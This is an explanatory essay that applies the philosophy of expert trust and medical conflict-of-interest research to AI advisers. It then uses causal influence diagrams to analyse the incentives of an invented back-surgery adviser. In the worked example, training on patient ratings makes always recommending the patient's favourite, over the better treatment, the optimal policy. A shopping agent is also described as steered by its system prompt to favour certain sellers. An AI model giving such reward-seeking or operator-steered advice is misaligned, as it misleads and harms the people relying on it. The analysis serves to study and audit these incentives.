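# Causal influence diagrams and conflict-of-interest checks for AI advisers

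## What does checking an adviser's interests mean, and what would it mean for an AI?

To check for a conflict of interest, the person receiving advice asks what the adviser stands to gain by giving it. This lets them weigh the advice without judging its content. Patients, juries and medical journals do this with human experts. For artificial intelligence, researchers have developed a method with a similar aim, the causal influence diagram. This graph links an AI system's decision to the quantity its training increases, and helps researchers work out what the system would gain by influencing anything in between, which may include the user. The check on humans comes from medical ethics and the theory of knowledge, and the diagrams come from computer science. People now ask AI systems for advice on many things they cannot judge for themselves, so it matters how well the diagrams could serve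 as a conflict-of-interest check on a trained model.

### Two experts who disagree

Take a patient with a bad back. One surgeon recommends an operation, another advises against it, and the patient knows too little medicine to tell who is right. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls this the novice/expert problem. A novice in Goldman's sense either has no opinions in the field or has too little confidence in them to settle the dispute that way. A scientist sizing up another scientist is better off, because she can start from her own views of the subject. Goldman asks whether someone who remains a novice can still have good reason to believe one expert over the other, and lists five places to look for it:

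1. the arguments each expert gives for her own view and against her rival's;
2. agreement from other experts;
3. appraisals by "meta-experts", people who assess the experts' competence, including formal credentials;
4. evidence of the experts' interests and biases;
5. the experts' track records.

Most of these are harder to use than they look. An expert's argument rests largely on what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth the novice cannot check. But the novice can watch the experts respond to each other. If one surgeon answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, that is some evidence that the first is more expert, though a well-coached speaker can give the same impression.

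Counting heads has a subtler fault, which Goldman brings out with Bayes' rule. Let $X$ and $Y$ stand for the facts that two experts each believe a hypothesis $H$. The weight of their joint opinion is

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg H)}$$

If the second expert follows the first blindly, she agrees whether $H$ is true or false. Both probabilities in the right-hand fraction are then 1, so her agreement adds no evidence for $H$. It adds evidence only if she is more likely to agree when $H$ is true than when it is false, and a novice often doesn't know whether she is. Credentials have some of the same problem, since Goldman regards them as another form of agreement among experts.

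Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because a claim that a layperson can't check today can become easy to check later. For example, anyone in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130 will be able to see whether a forecast of an eclipse that day was right. But a juror can't collect each expert witness's past record during a trial.

Interests are often easier to find out about, which is much of the appeal of checking them. Goldman's rule for using them is narrow. If a novice has excellent evidence of bias in one expert, no such evidence about her rival, and no other basis for preferring either, the novice is justified in trusting the rival more. If our patient learns that the surgeon who recommends operating owns part of the clinic, and that the other surgeon has no comparable tie, the patient may lean towards the other surgeon, but still can't conclude anything from this about whether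 the operation is a good idea.

The rule applies even when nobody is lying. Goldman points out that interests can also distort opinions that the expert sincerely holds, and cites evidence on sponsored research. A regular paid witness for the defence has an economic reason to give strong testimony, because her next engagement depends on it, though she may believe everything she says.

The rule depends on a difference between the two experts, so it doesn't help the novice when both have something to gain, as is often the case. A bias shared by a whole field is worse still, because a novice who turns to other experts for corroboration will consult people with the same bias. Goldman's example is a research community that habitually overstates its evidence to outsiders to attract funding. Something similar could happen with AI advisers. If two companies train their models towards the same objective,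 learning what that objective is gives a user no reason to prefer one model to the other.

### A fact about the situation

Many interests are harmless, so the check needs a way to identify the ones that matter. Medicine still builds on a definition from the political philosopher Dennis Thompson's *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), in which a conflict of interest is a set of conditions where a secondary interest tends to have undue influence on professional judgment about a primary interest. The primary interest is the purpose of the professional's work. Spevick's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research* (2003) quotes the definition with its examples: a patient's welfare or the validity of research is a primary interest, and financial gain is a secondary one. Secondary interests are mostly legitimate, such as a surgeon's need to earn a living, and become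 objectionable only when they outweigh the primary interest in a professional decision.

As the word "conditions" in the definition implies, a conflict of interest is a fact about someone's circumstances, and it exists whether or not the person ever gives in to it. The surgeon who owns part of the clinic has a conflict even if she has never recommended a needless operation. In *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, Thompson (2009) distinguishes a conflict from "the victory of the wrong interest", which occurs when, for example, a stake in a company actually distorts a doctor's judgment, and which may amount to negligence or bribery. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter by a committee that drew on Thompson's work, likewise treats a finding of conflict as a judgment about the situation and not about the professional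 in it.

Doctors sometimes object that we should look instead at their actual motives or the quality of their actual decisions. Thompson replies that an inquiry into motives would intrude on people's privacy and would usually fail, since many considerations go into a medical decision and the person making it may not know which one decided it. Thompson also argues that many of the people affected by the decisions cannot judge them, and those who can may only be able to do so after the damage is done. Goldman's novice has the same difficulty in judging experts. We look at the adviser's situation because we can observe it.

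The privacy objection is much weaker for an AI model, because few people think a model has private affairs to protect. It may well still be hard in practice to establish why the model gave a particular answer.

Thompson also grades the severity of conflicts by how likely the undue influence is and how much harm it could do. Influence is more likely when the secondary interest is larger, the relationship behind it is longer and closer, and the adviser has more freedom to decide. The harm depends on what is at stake, how widely the consequences spread and how much independent colleagues can review the decision. By these criteria, a laboratory technician with shares in a drug company is usually less of a worry than a principal investigator with the same shares.

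Some divided loyalties are conflicts of obligation rather than conflicts of interest. The National Academies committee uses this term when a doctor must choose between a contagious patient's confidentiality and the safety of someone the patient could infect, because both duties are primary. The distinction is harder to apply to AI. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) treats a developer's own definition of harmlessness as a possible interference with an AI agent's loyalty to its user. A developer could reply that avoiding harm to third parties is also a primary duty, in which case a refusal to help reflects a conflict of obligation. Which description fits depends on what the adviser owes and to whom, and this is less settled for AI systems than for doctors.

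### How training gives a model something like a stake

A surgeon's interests come from her life outside the consulting room, including her income, reputation and friends. A model has no such life, so training is the obvious place to look for anything that might act as an interest.

Developers usually begin by training a language model to predict the next fragment of text in a large body of writing. Many then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a grader gives each one a numerical score, the reward. The grader may be a person, a program that runs a test, or another model trained to imitate people's ratings. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal settings slightly, which shifts the model towards answers like those that scored well and away from answers like those that scored badly. Over many rounds, this raises some quantity, typically the average reward,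 which is called the objective. Training changes the model's policy, the rule it uses to turn observations into decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) calls a policy optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility, where utility is the quantity that the objective measures.

A made-up case shows how this can come apart from good advice. Suppose a developer trains a model to answer questions about back surgery, and the grader is the user, who rates each answer from 0 to 1. Answers that promise a quick recovery get 0.9 on average. Answers that warn of a slow one get 0.6. If the model gives the cheerful answer with probability $p$, its expected reward is

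$$0.9p + 0.6(1-p) = 0.6 + 0.3p$$

This is highest at $p = 1$, so the optimal policy always promises a quick recovery. The facts about recovery do not appear in the sum. They would appear if the grader were a surgeon who checked each answer against the patient's scans, or if users rated the answers a year after the operation. An objective therefore creates a conflict of interest only when an answer can raise the reward without serving the person who asked.

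A model's reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to adjust the model, not a payment the model receives. By the time a patient consults the finished system, there is often no grader, although the company may save users' ratings for the next round of training. Unlike the surgeon with a share in the clinic, who stands to make money from the next operation, the model has mostly been scored already, and the effect of that scoring remains in its policy. Training may also stop well short of the optimal policy. The objective therefore shows which behaviour training favoured, but whether the finished model behaves that way has to be tested.

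### What corresponds to what

Some philosophers doubt that AI systems should be compared with human experts. Majszak and Sartori reply to one such critic, Boisseau, that the analogy need only show that an AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that it is an expert. Present-day systems probably lack the intentions that testimony normally requires, so Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, suggests treating them as if they were human testifiers for the purpose of a particular question, while keeping track of where the likeness fails. Bell also discusses the philosopher Rico Hauswald's counterpart of Goldman's problem, in which a layperson has to choose between two AI systems. The same as-if approach can be applied to interests, by asking what a model stands to gain without supposing that it wants anything.

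The proposed correspondence then runs as follows.

| Human expert | Trained model |
|---|---|
| The expert's stake in what the listener decides | The objective that training pushes the model to increase |
| A payment that depends on the advice | A causal path from the model's output to its reward |
| The interest that the expert discloses | The training setup that the developer publishes |

Only parts of this have a precedent in the literature. Goldman's paper never mentions AI. In *AI loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) compare AI assistants with doctors, lawyers and financial advisers on this point. They ask developers to open a system's goal functions to users or auditors, who could then see whether those goals match the user's. This is close to pairing disclosure with a published training setup. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) also extends disclosure from human advisers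 to AI. It argues that conflicts are likely when users do not know a conversational agent's incentive structure, and that an agent with a duty of loyalty would have to disclose a conflict, remove it or decline to serve. But a human adviser usually makes the disclosure herself, whereas a published training setup comes from the developer, who may have its own interests in how the setup looks.

The causal path comes from Everitt and colleagues, whose diagrams trace routes from a decision to its utility. They say the field closest to their work is mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules to shape how rational agents behave. They do not discuss human advisers, so matching the path with an expert's fee and the objective with the expert's stake is an inference from their work.

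In the philosophy thesis *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, DuVall (2026) tests language models against eleven marks of a credible expert, including Goldman's five, and concludes that a model could in principle have eight, which do not include freedom from bias. DuVall observes that a language model cannot own shares in a tobacco company, but it can take on the biases of the people who wrote its training data, and its owners can alter its training to favour certain messages. Neither of these sources of bias is the training objective. Biased data are also a poor match for a conflict of interest, because a surgeon who learned from outdated textbooks is biased too but has nothing to gain from it.

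The interest in question could be the model's own, though the older sources are mostly sceptical of this. Aguirre and colleagues write that an AI presumably has no interest of its own, such as salary or pride. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, mentions freedom from social and economic pressures as part of the appeal of deferring completely to AI, a position Lange goes on to reject. In January 2025, *Governing AI Agents* reported that evidence of AI agents pursuing self-interest was limited but growing. If the correspondence holds, a model with no salary or pride could still have something that works like a stake, because training has favoured some of its answers over others for reasons unrelated to the user's welfare.

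The interest could also belong to the developer, which may profit when its assistant steers purchases or keeps people talking. Or it could belong to the business deploying the model, which can write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that generally take priority over the user's. *AI Agents and the Law* describes a shopping agent whose system prompt favours certain sellers even when a lower price is available elsewhere.

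Our patient could meet all of these in one conversation. A clinic's website might run a model from a company that sells advertising. The model's training might have favoured cheerful answers, and the clinic's system prompt might tell it to recommend the clinic's own surgeons. The published training setup could reveal the preference for cheerful answers, but not the clinic's instructions, because the clinic wrote them after training ended.

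## How well does the check work on human experts?

When a surgeon who owns part of a clinic recommends a back operation, the patient usually can't tell whether she is lying or believes her own advice. The patient doesn't need to know this to decide how far to trust the advice. Either way, the surgeon will recommend operations in some cases where a surgeon without a share would not, so her recommendation is weaker evidence that the patient needs one. The difference matters more to anyone trying to fix the problem, because a threat of punishment may deter a liar, but an expert who believes what she says won't think it applies to her.

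### How much to discount

Bayes' rule gives the size of the correction. Let $H$ be the claim that surgery would help, and $E$ the surgeon's endorsement of it. If the patient starts from even odds, belief in the claim after the endorsement should be

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid H) + P(E \mid \neg H)}$$

If a neutral surgeon endorses such claims 80% of the time when they are true and 20% of the time when they are false, her endorsement should raise the patient's belief from 50% to 80%. If a surgeon with a stake in operating endorses 95% of true claims and 60% of false ones, her endorsement should raise that belief from 50% to only about 61% (0.95/1.55).

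Her refusal is much stronger evidence. She declines to endorse 5% of true claims and 40% of false ones, so if she advises against surgery, the patient's belief that the claim is false should rise to 0.40/0.45, or about 89%. The same advice from the neutral surgeon would raise it only to 80%. Advice against the adviser's own interest deserves extra weight, provided the patient has identified that interest correctly, since a surgeon who turns away a difficult case may be protecting her success rate.

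These figures are invented, and a real patient would not know the 60% figure. If the surgeon endorsed only 30% of false claims, the patient should still be 76% confident in a claim she endorses. If she endorsed 90% of them, the patient should be just over 51% confident. The patient can work out from the stake alone which way to correct, but not how far. We need evidence about how experts with stakes behave to estimate the size of the correction.

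### What happens when a company pays

Goldman relies on a study by Friedberg and colleagues (1999), who compared published economic analyses of new cancer drugs by sponsor. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38% of the analyses sponsored by nonprofits and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Such analyses weigh a drug's benefits against its cost and leave the analyst a good deal of choice. In a further comparison in 2001, the same group moderated its conclusions about costs.

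Research on statins, which lower cholesterol, shows a nearly identical gap. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* covers 89 economic evaluations. None of the 54 with industry sponsors reached an unfavourable or neutral conclusion, but 13 of the other 35 did. Most of the gap came from studies of people who did not yet have heart disease, where 11 of the 19 evaluations without industry sponsors were unfavourable or neutral. Among studies of patients who already had heart disease, only 2 of the 16 without industry sponsors were unfavourable or neutral, and the difference from sponsored studies was not significant. Sponsorship may matter most where the answer is debatable, though the numbers are small.

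Across medicine, the gap is narrower. The 2017 version of *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, drew on 75 papers about drug and device studies. Industry-sponsored studies reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as other studies (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). They reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51), although Cochrane rated the evidence on conclusions as low quality.

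The sponsored studies looked no worse on the usual tests of method, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments. They did better on blinding, which keeps patients or researchers from knowing who gets which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their results less often than those of other studies did (risk ratio 0.83). This is a problem for novices, who are likely to read only the conclusion.

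The degree of company involvement also seems to matter. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* looked at 409 trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor's treatment in 92% of those funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding.

Some studies have not found the usual pattern. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, a meta-analysis of animal experiments, found the opposite in the experiments' results, although 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies had conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of 28 of the others. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* found no significant link between funding and conclusions in 67 trials of additives to infant formula, but only 11 of these clearly had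 non-industry funding, which is too few to rule out a link.

The evidence is thinner for recommendations, which are what our patient wants. *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*, a 2020 *BMJ* review by Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, covers 21 studies of guidelines, advisory committee reports, opinion pieces and narrative reviews. Documents whose authors had financial conflicts recommended the drug or device 1.26 times as often as documents whose authors had none (confidence interval 1.09 to 1.44). The reviewers had not planned this combined analysis, and the interval for each document type alone includes no difference. Opinion pieces had the highest ratio, 2.62, but the interval was wide, from 0.91 to 7.55.

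The ratio for guidelines alone was also 1.26, with an interval of 0.93 to 1.69. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* concludes that the real influence of conflicts on guidelines remains uncertain. A second version of the review, Cochrane's *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines*, still advises patients and doctors to rely mainly on documents by authors without financial conflicts. That seems sensible when readers have a choice, since they lose little by doing so.

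### From averages to one expert

None of these ratios can establish that money distorted a particular expert's judgment. One reason is that companies may back better drugs. Suppose half the claims that reach our two imaginary surgeons are true. The neutral surgeon will endorse 50% of them, and the surgeon with a stake 77.5%. But the neutral surgeon would also endorse 77.5% if about 96% of the claims she saw were true. Someone who only counts endorsements can't distinguish a biased expert from an honest one who saw more true claims. Nejstgaard and colleagues had a similar worry about 15 of their 21 studies, in which the documents might have differed in other ways, such as in the drugs they covered.

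Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, avoided much of this problem by comparing trials of the same pairs of psychiatric drugs with different funders. The antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by Effexor's maker, Wyeth, but in only one of the three with other funding. Across 509 published trials, a drug appeared 49% more effective, relative to the other treatments in the trial, when its manufacturer was the sponsor. As suspected, companies also tested more effective drugs, and they chose weaker competitors to test them against, so the analysis had to hold the pair of drugs fixed.

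Most of the effect arose because trials in which the sponsor's drug did well were more likely to be published. Differences in dose, length or patients explained little. So a published company trial may be perfectly honest, and a reader can't detect the distortion by studying one report, however carefully, because it lies in which trials get published.

Even if conflicts change recommendations on average, the average is little help in judging any one of them. Suppose authors without conflicts recommend a drug in 50 out of 100 documents, and authors with conflicts recommend it in 63 out of 100, which gives the ratio of 1.26. If the conflicts explain the whole difference, about 50 of those 63 recommendations would have been favourable anyway. Roughly one in five results from a conflict, and the reader can't tell which.

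### Telling the listener

The check also depends on listeners correcting reasonably for a stake once they know about it. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, surveyed academic economists and a representative sample of the American public. Each person read nine short descriptions of research findings and rated how much they believed each one. They then read a randomly chosen statement about the author's interests and reported how it affected their belief. On average, a conflict reduced trust by 28%.

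That figure understates how much less readers value a conflicted paper, because readers who know that conflicts are common already discount a paper somewhat before learning whether it has one. In the surgeon example, if the patient thinks 40% of surgeons have a stake, an endorsement from an unknown surgeon should raise belief to about 70%. Learning that she has a stake lowers this to 61%, and learning that she has none raises it to 80%. Barrios and colleagues adjusted for how often conflicts occur and estimated that readers value a conflicted paper 61% as much as an otherwise identical paper without a conflict.

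The size of the payment made only a small difference. A consulting fee of $10,000 cut trust by 37%, and a fee of $1 million cut it by 44%. Barrios and colleagues think this fits motivated reasoning better than researchers selling their conclusions. But these figures are evidence of what readers suspect, and they don't establish why researchers go wrong.

Readers may also correct too little. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this by having participants estimate the value of the coins in a jar, with advice from others who had a better view of it. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was high. Advisers who had to disclose this gave more exaggerated advice than those whose interest stayed hidden, and the estimators did not discount it enough.

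A made-up case shows how a warning could do harm. Say the jar holds $20, and an adviser with a hidden interest suggests $24, which the listener accepts. If the adviser has to disclose her interest, she suggests $28 instead. The listener is now wary, so he takes off $2 and settles on $26.

In a follow-up paper, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined two reasons why advisers might exaggerate after disclosing a conflict of interest. Advisers may exaggerate strategically, because they expect the listener to discount the advice, or they may feel morally licensed to exaggerate because the listener has been warned. Both reasons require the adviser to react to the disclosure, which may not happen when someone else makes it, as an AI company does for its model.

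Sah repeated the experiment in 2019, and FORRT's public atlas of replications lists the attempt as successful in its entry on *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. Yet Sah, like the original researchers, found little or no effect on the people receiving the advice. Listeners who got a disclosure did not clearly discount the advice more than those who didn't, and they were not clearly less accurate. The evidence that disclosure harms listeners is therefore weaker than the evidence that it does little to protect them.

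Disclosure does better under some conditions. In laboratory experiments, Koch and Schmidt found that it reduced bias when listeners got feedback and advisers could build a reputation, and Church and Kuang found the same when listeners could punish bad advice. Critics reply that these experiments made it unrealistically obvious that the advisers were lying. Patients may also never get such feedback. According to *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, disclosure rules are especially common for what economists call credence goods, whose quality the buyer can't judge even afterwards. For example, a patient whose back improves after surgery can't tell whether it would have improved without it.

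All of this assumes that the listener hears about the conflict. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites a 2019 review in which 32% of guideline authors had undisclosed financial conflicts. In the survey by Barrios and colleagues, only 2% of the economists believed their profession disclosed its conflicts appropriately.

### When everyone has a stake

Goldman's rule favours the expert without a known bias, but there may be no such expert. Guerrero argues in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts* that almost every expert has interests to disclose if we count reputation, power and the wish to have one's views accepted, as well as money. We already know that mechanics and lawyers want our business, so disclosing it adds little. Guerrero considers disclosure necessary but far from sufficient. It also doesn't help a novice judge whether someone is an expert.

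Goldman replies that a novice may still use any non-negligible difference between the two experts' interests. The direction of those interests can help too. Suppose the patient also consults a doctor who works for an insurance company and has an interest in avoiding operations. This doctor is the mirror image of the surgeon, endorsing 40% of true claims and 5% of false ones. If the surgeon recommends the operation and the insurer's doctor advises against it, as their interests would lead us to expect, their opinions cancel exactly and the patient is back at 50%. But if both recommend it, and they judged independently, the patient's belief should rise to about 93%. Almost all of this increase comes from the insurer's doctor, who is speaking against his interest.

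Guerrero likewise argues that consensus counts for more when the experts who agree have different incentives. A whole field can also share a bias that doesn't involve money. Goldman mentions feminist epistemologists' concern that a field that excludes certain viewpoints may fail to gather some kinds of evidence, or to see why that evidence matters.

Colleagues may also be poor judges of each other's conflicts. In the survey by Barrios and colleagues, economists who study competition between firms were more forgiving than financial economists of an antitrust paper by an author who had been an expert witness in a similar case, but less forgiving of a paper about a trading strategy by a financial consultant. Asking someone from another field may not solve this, because neighbouring fields compete for funds and recognition, and Goldman doubts that novices can weigh an accusation from a rival.

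Defenders of scientific consensus often answer that a researcher who overturned it would win enormous rewards, so not all the incentives favor agreeing with it. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that the rewards exist but doubts that they settle the matter. Strong evidence against a theory as broad as evolution would take many years to collect and would probably need the cooperation of other laboratories. Financial and social pressure could stop such a project long before it earned anyone those rewards. Levy does not think this has happened in climate science or evolutionary biology, but argues that a novice who seriously wonders whether it has can't find out by thinking about incentives.

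### Can novices apply it at all?

Levy's main objection applies to all five of Goldman's sources of evidence. On interests, Levy observes that climate sceptics and climate scientists accuse each other of having financial motives. Many scientists do depend on grants for their salaries, and most care about prestige. A novice would have to know how the field works to judge whose interests do more damage, and by definition doesn't. Clever funders make this harder, as when the tobacco industry paid for real research into rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking. Levy thinks it takes expertise to see why that money corrupted research in a way that government grants do not.

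Levy compares the novice's position with epistemic trespassing, in which an expert judges questions outside her own field. If trained experts are unreliable at this, novices should expect to do no better at settling a dispute between experts. On Levy's account, people use tests like Goldman's to extend trust they already have. For example, people who trust a university will trust its professors, and people who distrust a funder will distrust those it pays. Someone who starts by trusting the wrong sources will apply the same tests just as carefully and end up further from the truth.

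The survey by Barrios and colleagues provides some support for this. Political conflicts reduced trust by 17% on average, but the reduction varied widely with the politics of the reader and author when Democrats and Republicans judged each other's work.

The objection is most persuasive for long public disputes in which both sides have credentials, funding and practised speakers. It is less persuasive when a patient learns that one surgeon owns part of the clinic and the other does not. The patient has to trust whoever reported the ownership, but can tell which way it would bias the surgeon's advice without knowing anything about surgery. Levy accepts that the tests screen out some bad advice and that a reminder to look for a financial interest is sometimes useful. The patient still doesn't know how much to correct for the bias, and the research on sponsorship provides only averages.

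Levy would rather improve the conditions in which people receive advice than train them to judge it. When buyers and sellers stopped knowing each other personally, trade associations and stock exchanges took over some of the vouching, and Levy wants something comparable for expert claims. In medicine, for example, leading journals began in 2005 to require researchers to register trials in advance as a condition of publication. Oostrom found that the sponsorship effect was smaller afterwards, though other changes in the same period may have contributed. Readers benefited without having to assess anyone's motives.

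Another approach is to give the expert a stake in being right. Guerrero gives the example of the officials responsible for preparing China Southern Airlines for the year 2000 computer bug, who were flying on one of its planes when the new year began. This works only when everyone can see the outcome, and a badly chosen target can make things worse, as when executives whose pay depends on the share price commit fraud to raise it.

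Institutions that assess conflicts of interest on the public's behalf also rely on people to do this. Under American rules for federally funded research, reviewers assess the financial interests that other researchers disclose. In an experiment modelled on these rules, Bruton and Sacco found that reviewers' assessments tended to follow their own interests or those of their institutions.

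## How does a causal influence diagram show what an AI adviser stands to gain?

A patient who learns of a surgeon's conflict of interest still has to guess how much it affects the surgeon's advice. With an AI adviser, some of this guesswork is avoidable in principle, because someone chose its objective and an analyst who has that objective can work out which advice would score best. The analyst can use a causal influence diagram to organise the calculation and to answer some questions before knowing any numerical values.

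### One adviser, two facts

Suppose the patient with the bad back asks an AI model to choose between exercises (option A) and an operation (option B). This invented case has six variables:

- $T$ is the option that would in fact be better for the patient. It is A with probability 0.8 and B otherwise.
- $F$ is the patient's favourite before asking. It is A or B with equal chance, independently of $T$.
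- $D$ is the recommendation. The adviser sees both $T$ and $F$ before making it.
- $C$ is reassurance, which is 1 if $D = F$ and 0 otherwise.
- $Y$ is the outcome, which is 1 if $D = T$ and 0 otherwise. The patient always follows the advice.
- $U$ is the patient's rating, $U = 0.7C + 0.3Y$, which training uses as the reward.

The diagram has a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one directly affects another:

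$$F \to C \leftarrow D \to Y \leftarrow T, \qquad C \to U \leftarrow Y, \qquad F \to D \leftarrow T$$

$D$ is the decision node and $U$ the utility node. The last two arrows point into the decision and mark what the adviser can see when it decides. Everitt and colleagues call these information links in *Agent Incentives*. The diagram's arrows cannot form a loop, and none can leave the utility node.

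We can't determine the best advice from the arrows alone. We need what Everitt and colleagues call a structural causal influence model, which consists of the diagram, a function for every variable except the decision, and a probability distribution over the independent sources of chance that serve as inputs to those functions. The list above describes one such model. The decision has no function because the policy supplies one. Once we specify a policy, we have an ordinary causal model, and we can compute the expected rating or what would happen if something forced a variable to take a different value.

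The best policy is easy to find here. Half the time the favourite is also the better option, and recommending it earns a rating of 1. The other half, recommending the favourite earns 0.7 and recommending the better option earns 0.3. The expected ratings are therefore

$$\text{always the favourite: } 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.85$$

$$\text{always the better option: } 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.65$$

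So the optimal policy always recommends the favourite, even though the adviser can see which option is better. Its patients get the right treatment half the time. An adviser that knew nothing about its patients and recommended exercises to everyone would be right 80% of the time.

### What the adviser would gain by knowing

The first of the four incentive concepts is value of information. A variable has it if the adviser could reach a higher expected rating by observing the variable before deciding. We measure it by comparing the best achievable rating with and without the information link. An adviser that sees both facts can get 0.85. If it can't see $F$, the best it can do is recommend the better option, for 0.65, so observing $F$ is worth 0.20. If it can't see $T$, it can still recommend the favourite and get 0.85, so the value of knowing which treatment would work is 0.

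Often an analyst has the diagram but not the numbers. The test for value of information then uses d-separation, a rule that identifies when learning one variable can't tell us anything more about another, given what we already know. The analyst traces every path between the two variables, ignoring which way the arrows point, and checks whether all of them are blocked. A variable we already know usually blocks a path that runs through it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that recommends a daily calorie intake. The right intake depends on the user's physical activity, which the system can't see. It can see a step count from a fitness tracker and an estimate of walking distance based only on that count. The step count is useful evidence of activity, but the distance estimate adds nothing because its only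 connection to activity runs through the step count, which the system already has.

The rule reverses where two arrows point into the same node. A burglar and a small earthquake can both set off an alarm, and learning about one normally doesn't change how likely the other is. But if we know that the alarm went off, learning about the earthquake makes a burglar less likely. A shared effect blocks the path between its causes until we know that the effect occurred, or know something that results from it.

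Everitt and colleagues' theorem applies this rule after adding an information link from the variable to the decision, if there isn't one already. The diagram admits value of information for the variable if and only if d-separation leaves the variable connected to at least one utility node that the decision can affect, given the decision and everything else the adviser sees. The test doesn't apply to consequences of the decision, such as $C$ and $Y$, because the added link would make a loop. For our adviser, the path $F \to C \to U$ is open because nobody knows at the time of the recommendation how reassured the patient will be. The path $T \to Y \to U$ is also open. The diagram therefore admits value of information for both $F$ and $T$, although with our numbers only $F$ has it.

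Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, explains that a graphical test is sound if, whenever it rules out an incentive, no decision problem with that diagram has the incentive. It is complete if it rules out every incentive that can be ruled out from the diagram alone. Everitt and colleagues proved both properties for all four tests. So if the diagram is right, an incentive that a test rules out is absent, while one that it doesn't rule out would arise under some choice of functions and probabilities, though not necessarily the actual one.

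### What the advice would follow

There is a response incentive on a variable when every optimal policy changes its decision in response to some change in that variable. Our adviser has only one optimal policy, which is to recommend the favourite. Its advice changes if the favourite changes from exercises to an operation, but not if the better option changes. So there is a response incentive on $F$ and none on $T$, although the patient needs advice that responds to $T$ rather than $F$.

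The graphical test starts by deleting every information link that the d-separation rule shows to be useless, which leaves what Everitt and colleagues call the minimal reduction. The diagram admits a response incentive on a variable if and only if the minimal reduction has a path along the arrows from that variable to the decision. The test deletes neither of our adviser's links, so the diagram admits a response incentive on each fact.

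Value of information and response incentives often occur together, but a variable can have one without the other. Everitt and colleagues describe a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In their example, race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the student's education, and gender has no effect on grades. The test removes the link from gender to the prediction because gender doesn't help predict grades. Race has a response incentive because it affects the prediction through the school. It has no value of information because the school is already an input, and adding race would not improve the prediction. If the university hides the school from the predictor, race loses its response incentive because it can no longer affect the prediction, but it gains value of information because adding it would now improve the prediction.

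An AI adviser could pick up a patient's favourite in the same indirect way. Suppose it never sees $F$ but reads the patient's message, and patients who want an operation describe their pain differently from those who don't. Then there is a path from $F$ through the message to the recommendation, so the favourite can influence the advice even if the patient never states it.

Response incentives can also be desirable. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a shutdown button, which we want an AI system to respond to. Patients would likewise welcome a response incentive on $T$.

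### What the adviser would gain by changing

The other two concepts are about influence. A variable has value of control if the adviser would gain from being able to set it, whether or not it can. In symbols, $X$ has positive value of control if

$$\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] < \max_{\pi,\, g} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U_{g}]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $g$ is a new rule for $X$ that the agent also gets to choose. The new rule may depend only on things that already have arrows into $X$. In our diagram nothing points to $F$, so the adviser could fix the favourite but couldn't match it to each patient's better option. The best choice would be to make everyone favour exercises. Always recommending exercises would then earn 1 for the 80% of patients who are better off with them and 0.7 for the rest, an average of 0.94. Being able to set $F$ is therefore worth 0.09.

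The diagram admits value of control for a variable if and only if its minimal reduction has a path that follows the arrows from the variable to the utility node. The rating itself meets this condition trivially, and so do $F$, $T$, $C$ and $Y$. However, the adviser makes only one recommendation, and it cannot change the patient's favourite, which the patient settled on before asking.

The fourth concept, the instrumental control incentive, leaves out whatever the agent can't affect. It is present on a variable when the agent's decision can affect its utility by way of that variable. Everitt, Fox and colleagues suggest a way to picture this in a later introduction to the subject. Imagine that the agent has two copies of its decision. One acts on the world only through the variable in question, and the other acts in every other way. If changing the first copy would change the utility, the variable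 has an instrumental control incentive. The formal condition is that for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some alternative decision $d$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \text{what the agent sees}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \text{what the agent sees}]$$

Here $U_{X_d}$ is the utility if $X$ took the value it would have had under $d$, while everything else followed from the decision the agent actually made.

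Suppose a patient wants an operation but would be better off with exercises. The adviser recommends the operation, so $C = 1$, $Y = 0$ and the rating is 0.7. If only reassurance responded as though the adviser had recommended exercises, the patient would be disappointed and the outcome would still be bad, so the rating would fall to 0. If only the outcome responded that way, the patient would recover while still feeling reassured, so the rating would rise to 1. Reassurance and outcome therefore both have an instrumental control incentive, but the favourite does not.

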